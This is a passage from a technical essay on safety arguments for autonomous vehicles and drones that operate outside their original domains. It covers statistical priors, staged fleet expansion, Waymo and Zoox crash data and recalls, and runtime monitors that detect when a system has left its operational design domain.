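They could be wrong about that. Suppose they add night flights because pilots find the dark difficult, but the drone navigates by infrared and fails mostly in low sun. The test would then be easier than real use. A defect in the test-generation software could also change the mix within a class.

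The argument is weaker when testers choose classes because earlier systems had more software faults in them. That history describes systems in general, but this drone's faults may be in other classes. Salako and colleagues therefore apply the inequality only to the expected values of $X_A$ and $X_B$.

They also describe an industrial controller built for non-critical work. It has little formal evidence but a long, excellent record in environment A. The new environment, B, has fewer of the input sequences that usually trouble such products, and nobody has reported the controller as especially unreliable elsewhere. An assessor can be fairly confident that it will do as well in B, but must allow for a small chance that it will do worse, possibly much worse. For instance, a busy plant might restart its controllers every week while a quiet one leaves them running for months. A counter that overflows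 after 50 days would then cause trouble only in the quiet plant.

### Two meanings of "no worse"

The stress test and the controller both support the statement "B is probably no worse than A", but they support different versions of it. In a sound stress test, B is no worse whatever the failure probability in A turns out to be. For the controller, the assessor knows only that such moves usually turn out well. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the stronger version "unconditional improvement". It requires

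$$P(X_B \le X_A \mid X_A \in I) = \phi$$

for every interval $I$ of possible failure probabilities in A that has some prior probability. This excludes the four-part prior for the car, in which B is always worse when A is nearly perfect.

As the clean record in A grows without limit, the odds that B meets the bound now approach

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n_B}$$

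This is the formula for a single environment with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. An endless record in A therefore raises the company's starting confidence from 90% to 95%, as much as about 75 million miles in B would. Under the weaker version, with no miles in B, confidence peaks at about 94%, falls to 86% after 10 billion miles in A, and eventually approaches zero.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove only the limit and leave the exact result for a finite record to later work. They note that if a regulator required no more confidence than $\phi$, experience in A could in theory make testing in B unnecessary. The claim about B would then depend almost entirely on a number set by someone's judgment.

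The wording of the company's belief about the engineering goal also matters. With 75 million clean miles in A, none in B and the weaker version of "no worse", the company can claim about 92% confidence if that belief covers both cities, but just under 90% if it covers only A.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the weaker version to a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive through the summer in the same city. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility in dense traffic, make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. They use this difference to motivate $\phi = 0.9$ but give no calculation linking the two. For a bound of one failure in 1,000 scenarios, they find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

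Their confidence figures look too high. With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence without any winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. The four-part prior described above, adjusted to their numbers, satisfies all their stated conditions but gives 82.7% and 84.7% in the two cases, so the true worst-case confidence can't be higher than that.

An assessor who trusted that each of the two groups of scenarios was as hard in summer as in winter could reuse far more of the winter record. The larger of the two groups' ratios of summer share to winter share is 0.91/0.86, or about 1.06. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule for changed mixes would then let 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios support the same bound as about 945 failure-free summer ones.

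### Deploying gradually

Developers often start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. At first, a small doubt about the design can account for most of the risk, but a short accident-free record greatly reduces that doubt. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines that 10% of new airliner types have an accident on one flight in 100. A type that bad has only a 0.004% chance of completing its first 1,000 flights without an accident.

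Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for deployment. They calculate the probability of no mishap over a stated amount of future operation, instead of a bound on the failure probability. This requires a different worst-case prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst prior for one kind of claim can give optimistic results for another.

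The assessor states a probability $P$ that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Let $k$ be the ratio of future to past operation, and $u$ the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past without a mishap. The conservative probability of a mishap-free future is

$$\min_{0 \le u \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,u^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,u}$$

Suppose a driverless truck has made 1,000 trips in a mine without a mishap, and its engineers were 92% confident beforehand that it had no relevant fault. For the next 5,000 trips, the worst case is a fault that causes a mishap about once in 2,700 trips, because a truck with more frequent mishaps would probably have had one already, and a truck with less frequent mishaps would be less likely to have one soon. A truck with this fault had a 69% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips without a mishap, so the probability of a fault falls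 from 8% to 5.7%. Such a truck has an 84% chance of a mishap in the next 5,000 trips. The overall probability of a mishap in those trips is therefore about 4.8%, so the engineers can claim 95% confidence that the truck will complete five times as many trips as it has already made without a mishap.

If the fleet grows, it uses up those trips sooner. With vehicles joining at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After time $t$, the confidence extends over a further time $h$ given by

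$$(t+h)^2 = (1+k)\,t^2, \qquad h = \left(\sqrt{1+k}-1\right)t$$

For $k = 5$, $h$ is about 1.45 times the calendar time elapsed.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% | Future calendar time with steady growth, as a multiple of time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

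Most of the 95% therefore comes from the prior. An assessor who thinks the system has only a 50% chance of being free of relevant faults can still use the method, but must expand much more slowly.

Suddenly expanding a fleet can sharply shorten the period engineers can be confident about. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. If the fleet stayed at five, the engineers could be 95% confident about the next ten years. If they instead start adding ten vehicles a month, that period drops to ten months. If they add three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it is about 15 months.

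Bishop and colleagues consider the model suitable for the whole life of vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as factories and mines. For a car on public roads, they don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that it has no relevant faults. They suggest using confidence in a very low accident rate instead, but only for an early test period. If engineers are 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, they can claim 90% confidence that there will be no accident over three times as much driving as has already been done. One test car driven for a month without a mishap would justify running three cars for the next month, and then nine.

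The calculation no longer applies after a single mishap, because the mishap proves that the system has a fault. That limit is reasonable for a mine truck that should never have a mishap, but a large fleet of cars will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

The model also requires the vehicles' environments, hours of operation and mix of trips to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer of operation to predict the winter, and point out that one test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a later fleet will drive. A growing fleet can therefore change the mix even if the ODD stays the same.

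Expanding the ODD violates the condition. Suppose the mine opens a steep road that is often icy, and the truck's only fault is that it misjudges braking distance there. The 1,000 trips on the old roads could not have revealed this fault. If the engineers' original 92% confidence covered icy slopes, they are back to that figure. If they verified the truck only for the old roads, they have no figure for the new one and must make a new argument. A robotaxi company has to do the same each time it launches in a new city.

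### What could justify the belief

A developer expanding to B could still use the "no worse" method with a well-supported value of $\phi$. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made matters worse in the past, which takes a long history. If the developer starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, 18 earlier moves, none of which made matters worse, give a 95% probability that the next one won't either. Under the failure-free rule, the developer needs 59 such moves to show, with 95% confidence, that at most one in twenty makes matters worse. The moves must also be comparable, and the developer must have collected enough data after each one to know how it turned out.

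Data about the two environments can help show whether evidence from one applies to the other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list weather and lighting statistics, traffic density, route use and expert assessments of difficulty. But these describe what people find difficult, which may differ from what makes an autonomous system fail. For example, comparing rainfall in the two cities would not have predicted that the driving model trained in Boston would collide far more often in Singapore.

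A narrower domain can be more demanding. Drones assigned only to inspections in icing, for example, would stay within the old ODD but fail far more often. If B contains conditions that A never had, the record from A can't support the belief in those conditions.

The logs from A need enough detail to support the comparison. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows or stops a car's planned manoeuvre. A log might record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it stopped the car needlessly or missed a danger. The paper shows that an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion from such a log even when trying to use it conservatively. The distinction matters even more after a move, because the monitor's errors might be mostly needless stops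 in A but mostly missed dangers in B.

Experts can also be badly wrong about systems they have assessed thoroughly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. A developer can at least test the belief that B is no harder than A by comparing errors that are much more common than accidents. If the car misses 2% of pedestrians at a given distance in A, a few thousand sightings in B, with a safety driver at the wheel, are enough to show whether the miss rate there is closer to 2% or 4%. A similar rate wouldn't prove that accidents are equally rare in B, but a doubling would be a strong reason to stop claiming that B is no harder.

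## What the robotaxi record shows

Driverless taxis are the best-measured example of a system that keeps moving into new conditions. Waymo has expanded its service area many times since 2020 and publishes its mileage. Companies in the United States must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, but not how far the vehicles drove. Without that mileage, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate.

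### A domain that keeps growing

Waymo opened its first public service in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited start in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Growth has since sped up. In September 2026, Waymo began opening Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Around the start of November, it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The Bay Area zone alone now covers 350 square miles, according to a company figure in KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). The total is now 15 cities, according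 to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

The permitted conditions have also changed, widening in some ways and narrowing in others. Waymo's cars now use freeways in some cities, and in May 2026 the company introduced the Ojai, a vehicle better equipped for extreme weather. But in the same spring it took its cars off freeways for several weeks and tightened its weather limits, both after incidents.

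*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides that a system is ready, and mentions human benchmarks tailored to particular ODDs. A companion paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), covers every collision in 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix ODD, including those that simulation suggested would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over.

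The other kind of evidence is Waymo's comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, posted on a public "safety hub". The company calls these data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case. Local crash rates therefore appear well after a launch. Waymo published detailed figures for Austin in December 2025, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) noted, and for Atlanta in June 2026, in its post *From the road* (2026).

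By the end of June 2026, the hub covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The mileages for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta add up to that total, so it includes none from the other ten cities. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways. The hub therefore has the least data on the newest parts of the domain.

### Building a human benchmark

Crash counts alone are misleading for a growing fleet. Crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023.

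Robotaxi and human crash rates are comparable only if they count the same events. Robotaxi companies report even minor contacts, but NHTSA estimates that people never report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%. With this correction, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. Removing the correction reduces the benchmark to about 2.56 and the difference to 74%. The hub's comparison of airbag-deployment crashes needs no such correction, and Waymo has 82% fewer of those too.

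The miles have to match as well. Waymo's benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, but busy streets have more crashes than quiet ones, and a taxi goes where its customers are. In an invented city, people drive 20% of their miles downtown, with 6 injury crashes per million miles, and 80% in the suburbs, with 2. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is

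$$B = \sum_c w_c\,r_c = 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 4.4$$

where $w_c$ is the fleet's share of miles in area $c$ and $r_c$ is the human crash rate there. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would look 7% worse than people by the city average and 32% better by the fair benchmark. This is the weighted sum for failure probability again, with human crash rates in place of the system's.

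For the hub, Waymo makes this adjustment with a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, which matches the areas of each city where the cars drive. The hub doesn't describe any matching by hour. How often people crash varies by hour, so a fleet that works late into the night may still be compared with the wrong benchmark. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on an exact adjustment, because even if the adjustment had raised the injury benchmark by half, Waymo's rate would be about 73% below the unadjusted figure.

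The same weighting happens between cities. The table shows how much it matters, using the hub's figures for injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Share of Waymo's miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 34% | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 30% | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 25% | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 8% | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
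| Atlanta | 3% | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| All five | 100% | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

The 82% reduction depends on how Waymo's miles were divided among cities. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo had driven half its miles in Phoenix and half in Los Angeles, with each city's rates unchanged, the benchmark would be 2.22 and the reduction 68%.

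The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The usual benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, but Domonoske reported on NPR, in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, that many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professionals or with people driving well. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), came close to this by using ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than those drivers, while Cruise's, which then also operated in the city, crashed significantly more often. A good record for Waymo is therefore weak evidence about other companies' robotaxis.

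Newer cars are safer, but this seems to explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises results from Di Lillo and colleagues, who found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest vehicles.

### The Insurance Institute's study

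Most of these comparisons come from Waymo or depend on its choices, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They took the federal crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, along with cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. They then read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

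Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes passed that test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, including 64 in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction.

Press accounts disagree about this number. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says IIHS found roughly 65% fewer crashes "last year", but the IIHS study reports 68% fewer for 2021 to 2024. Waymo advertises different measures, 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

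With only 64 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 76% around the main result. Errors in judging which crashes were reportable could push it either way. About half of all human crashes go unreported, so counting every crash that a reasonable person would report holds Waymo to a stricter standard than the human drivers it is compared with. But the companies write the crash descriptions, which may leave out relevant details. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to code the same federal reports by a similar standard, and the model labelled 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. If the IIHS study missed crashes in this way, it made Waymo look better than it was.

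The results vary widely by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The San Francisco result is surprising because Waymo's hub reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, one of the largest for any city. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and IIHS describes no adjustment for which streets within a city the cars used. For injury crashes in all cities combined, IIHS and Waymo report similar reductions of 81% and 82%.

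They also agree about the kinds of crash that robotaxis avoid. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In the hub's data, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections is 96% below the benchmark. The rate for front-to-rear injury crashes is 48% below it, and these make up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

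Jang tested this by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so he could include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The language model that classified the crashes was right about 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that its errors don't explain the finding for single-vehicle crashes, but the finding for turning crashes is less secure.

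Jang also found a problem with comparing injuries. About 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car, which left fewer people who could be hurt. Among comparable serious crashes, 66% of the human ones caused an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when he counted only robotaxis with someone aboard, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. A city counting casualties should include the injuries avoided because cars were empty, but a passenger deciding whether to get in should disregard them. Airbag deployments are a more reliable basis for a claim about driving because they depend much less on how many people are aboard.

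### Failures inside the domain

While these averages were improving, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox recalled software after failures in less common conditions. In a recall of this kind, the company reports a defect to NHTSA and changes the software or operating limits of a fleet it owns, so cars are rarely returned.

The first 2026 case began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. That day Waymo used weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps to narrow what its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), calls the "approved scope of operation". The new scope excluded "additional" conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The word "additional" implies that the scope already excluded some such conditions, but evidently not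 the road and weather of 20 April, which Waymo excluded only after the incident, when its cars had driven more than 220 million miles.

Zoox's smoke recall is harder to classify. On 20 June, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it. An empty Zoox car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and later reversed under a remote worker's guidance. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it knew of no other event like this, and that its update "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke. The filing doesn't specify whether heavy smoke was inside the ODD. The existing capability shows that the developers had considered smoke, so heavy smoke was probably a rare condition inside the ODD rather than one they had forgotten.

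Freeway construction was plainly inside Waymo's operational design domain, because the company had approved driverless freeway driving and roadworks are part of that. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that on 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to recognise closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, and resumed on 25 June with new software.

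Every school day, school buses in Texas stop with their red lights and stop arms showing, and drivers must stop for them. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict other vehicles' behavior, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. The system had changed while its domain stayed the same. Waymo replaced the software in November.

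Illegal passes continued after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes its complaint that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates. In a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another pass on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Remote assistants are part of the system whose safety the company has to argue for, so a mistake like this counts against the system even when the software sends the right question.

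In an open letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that such scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". It treats them as an ordinary part of driving on public roads that any robotaxi must handle. The letter names no company and gives no rate or ODD.

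None of these documents describes a condition that was clearly missing from the developers' list. The cars had detected the water and stopped for the bus, and Zoox already had software for smoke. A better taxonomy of road conditions probably would not have prevented any of these failures. The smoke case, however, combined two conditions that developers might have tested separately, an obscured scene and missing cones.

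### How the average stayed good

A condition that a car always fails to handle can have little effect on its average crash rate. Suppose a new kind of hazard appeared once in every 10 million miles and caused an injury crash every time. It would raise Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which is still 80% below the human benchmark. Even if the hazard appeared once in every million miles, the rate would be 56% below the benchmark.

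Most of the failures above are missing from the average because nobody crashed. Streetsblog, a site that campaigns for safer streets, points out that crash statistics leave out passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. A patient may die because an ambulance arrives four minutes late, but the death wouldn't appear in any crash database. A claim about school buses needs its own failure rate, with each encounter with a stopped bus counted as one demand. Calculating that rate for Austin requires the number of times the cars stopped correctly as well as the 19 times they passed a bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but its filing doesn't give the comparison.

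The average also mixes many versions of the software. More than a third of the hub's miles come from the first half of 2026, and the rest come from earlier releases, including the one that introduced the school-bus fault.

Another weakness is that robotaxis share their software, so they can fail together. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did in the Bay Area on another. Engadget reported that a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis on roads in Wuhan. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes were independent, which is reasonable for most collisions between two cars, but such intervals would be too narrow for failures that affect many cars at once.

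### Predicting the next city

The five cities with published figures allow a rough prediction for a sixth. Human injury-crash rates differ between them by a factor of 3.4, but Waymo's differ only by a factor of 1.7, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. Waymo's rate is therefore a better basis for the prediction than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers, which depends on how often people crash in the new city. If they crash as rarely as people in Phoenix, a Waymo rate of 0.86 would be a 56% reduction instead of 82%.

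If the next city were a random draw from the same group as the first five, Waymo's rate there would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst of the six. But Waymo does not choose cities at random, and the new ones differ from the old ones in important ways. Denver has a long snowy winter and none of the five does, so the argument for driving there in winter has to rest on tests in snow, limits on when the cars may drive, or both.

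Evidence about the worst crashes accumulates slowly in any one city. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, which the hub lists as a 100% reduction. At the human rate of 0.22 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two over that distance on average, with a 15% chance of having none. Under the failure-free rule, Waymo needs nearly 14 million miles there without such a crash to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that its cars do better than human drivers. There is even less evidence about deaths alone, because the hub doesn't separate them from serious injuries.

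Waymo opens cities in stages, which limits the harm if its expectations are wrong, but the stages can be short. It began admitting the public gradually in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. By 14 October, anyone there could hail a ride, according to another Waymo post titled *From the road* (2026). Six weeks is long enough to discover frequent problems, such as cars blocking junctions or misreading local signs, but too short to learn much about serious crashes.

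The two construction incidents suggest watching during those weeks for different failures within the same ODD category. After Phoenix, Waymo improved how its cars recognise closed freeways. A month later, its cars in the Bay Area entered construction lanes in a different way, by driving between cones. Waymo was familiar with both cities, and most ODD descriptions would class both conditions as "freeway construction". An engineer who had counted the Phoenix fix as evidence for that whole category would have been too confident about the Bay Area.

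## Detecting that the system has left its domain

An assurance argument that covers only the ODD also needs the claim that the system either stays inside the ODD or detects that it has left and reaches a safe state. Detection alone is not enough. In one of the 2026 recalls, a robotaxi detected water that might be too deep to cross but kept driving.

### From measurement to a safe state

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs and may not operate in heavy snowfall. It makes three claims. The first is that the truck correctly classifies each attribute, such as road type and snowfall. The second is that it compares those values with the permitted ones and recognises a domain exit, meaning that conditions have left the ODD while it is driving. The third is that it then carries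 out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a state of acceptably low risk, usually a stop. The general template the paper started from had only the first two claims, so an engineer could have completed it by showing that the truck recognises heavy snow, without showing that it responds.

A vehicle can easily measure its speed, but it has to infer snowfall or road type from its sensors. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do this. They collected 2,320 photographs of 232 ODD elements, from lane markings to weather, and the best model recognised 73%. The photographs were clear and mostly taken by day, so a dark, wet road would probably be harder. On another set of street images, with more common objects, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, but 18% of its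 detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a stand-alone sensor in a car, but good enough to help people audit routes in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may miss less.

The system also has to act before it crosses the limit. Suppose the inspection drone needs four minutes to reach a landing site, the wind can rise by 1 metre per second each minute, and the wind sensor can read 1 metre per second too low. To land before the wind passes 12 metres per second, the drone must turn back when the sensor reads 7. It then cannot use much of the wind range it was built for. A drone that could predict whether the wind would keep rising could turn back less often. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD.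 The amount of warning varies, since a map shows a tunnel minutes ahead while a fog bank behind a bend may give no warning.

Someone also has to decide when the system may resume. If the drone took off again as soon as the wind fell to 11.9 metres per second, the next gust would ground it again. The operator could instead wait until the wind has stayed below 6 metres per second for ten minutes, and inspect the drone first if leaving its domain might have damaged it.

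Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often trucks in service miss snowfall and how often their minimal risk manoeuvres succeed. The first is hard to measure because a truck that misses snowfall has no record of it. The company would need another source, such as weather stations along the route.

### Three sources of risk

Let $e$ be the share of flights with a domain exit and $d$ the probability that the drone detects one. The overall failure probability is

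$$P = (1-e)\,\theta_{\text{in}} + e\,d\,\theta_{\text{fallback}} + e\,(1-d)\,\theta_{\text{out}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{in}}$ is the failure probability on flights that stay inside the ODD, $\theta_{\text{fallback}}$ the one for flights that end in an emergency landing, and $\theta_{\text{out}}$ the one for flights that continue outside the ODD because the drone hasn't noticed.

In this invented example, the operator doesn't launch the drone on gale days, but on 2% of flights the wind rises above the limit after take-off. The drone detects this on nine out of ten of those flights.

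| Flights | Share | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD throughout | 98% | 0.00046 | 0.00045 |
| Exit detected, emergency landing | 1.8% | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| Exit undetected | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| All flights | 100% | | about 0.0015 |

Inside its ODD the drone fails less than once per 1,000 flights, but overall it fails about 1.5 times per 1,000. Two-thirds of the failures come from the one flight in 500 on which it leaves the ODD without detecting it. Making the drone ten times as reliable inside the ODD would only lower the total to about 1.1 failures per 1,000 flights, while detecting 99% of exits instead of 90% would lower it to about 0.6.

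To show with 95% confidence that the drone detects at least 99% of exits from its domain, testers need about 300 exits without a miss. If the drone leaves its domain once in every 50 flights, that takes about 15,000 flights. Testers can stage exits to save time, but the detection rate then holds only for exits like the ones they staged.

A more sensitive monitor usually raises more false alarms, which add to the risk inside the ODD because each one causes an unnecessary emergency landing. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how safe the fallback is. With 99% detection, the drone could land needlessly on up to 27% of ordinary flights before the total failure rate rose above one in 1,000. If emergency landings failed once in 50 times instead of once in 500, that limit would fall to about 0.3%.

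### The MISRA state machine

The MISRA consortium, which publishes automotive safety guidelines, proposed a way to ensure that an argument covers all these cases. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) combines whether the vehicle is inside the ODD with whether the automated feature is active. Its example is a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams.

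| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | State 1: the feature drives in a jam | State 2: the feature is still driving after visibility has dropped |
| Feature inactive | State 3: the driver could switch it on | State 4: the driver is on the way to the motorway |

Both facts could in principle change at the same instant, but Birch and colleagues think this very unlikely. That leaves eight transitions, in each of which only one fact changes. When visibility drops and the driver takes over, the car therefore passes from state 1 to state 4 through state 2, however briefly. How long it stays in state 2 depends on how quickly the feature detects the exit and how quickly the driver responds.

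Developers then write safety claims for the states and transitions:

- In state 4, the feature detects that the car is outside the ODD and can't be switched on.
- In state 1, it drives safely and never causes an exit itself, for instance by leaving the motorway.
- If conditions leave the ODD, it notices in time and either hands over to an alert driver or reaches a minimal risk condition.
- It doesn't regularly hand back control because of common, predictable conditions.

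The last claim is easy to overlook. A feature that hands back control in every rain shower could satisfy the other claims and still make the driver take over several times a day, and each handover carries some risk. A handover is particularly dangerous when the driver isn't ready, because if the feature switches off as soon as the car leaves the ODD, there could be nobody driving.

The scheme is useful as a checklist, but it is an initial structure with no evidence from a real vehicle. It also fits driverless vehicles less well. A robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane after leaving its domain is still a hazard, but the four states don't distinguish it from one parked safely at the kerb.

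### Declared limits and unfamiliar inputs

One kind of monitor compares declared attributes, such as wind, speed or position, with the limits in the ODD. Another, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs that differ from the system's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

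An aircraft can be too far to one side of its approach path while the camera image looks ordinary. A position monitor catches this, but a detector of unfamiliar images may not. A camera defect can also fill the image with noise while the aircraft is exactly where it should be. Every declared attribute the aircraft measures is then within limits, so only a monitor that examines the image can detect the fault. Conditions nobody declared also require a monitor of this kind. Engineers can at best estimate the share of such conditions before deployment.

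Familiar inputs aren't necessarily inside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training images, only 64% met the limits on the aircraft's position and orientation. They removed the others. A detector built from the full set would have learned to treat many positions outside those limits as normal. An unfamiliar input may also be harmless, because a network can often handle images unlike any it was trained on.

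Simple rules on measured attributes are also easier to verify. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), from the German Aerospace Center, reports flight tests indicating that ODD monitoring can support both performance and safety. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes neural detectors because each would need its own training, assurance and even ODD. That is a good reason not to rely on a neural detector alone, but a system without one can still receive unfamiliar inputs.

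### How well the monitors work

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The first checked position and orientation. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged extreme values. They adapted it from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The third looked for unusual signals inside the network that could warn of a mistake. Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20% of the images.

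The published figures are shares of all images. The table shows them as miss rates and false-alarm rates, and adds the miss rate of a hypothetical monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors missed by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared attributes | 77% | 20% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar images | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Network's internal signals | 80% | 8% | 89% |
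| All three | 52% | 39% | 59% |

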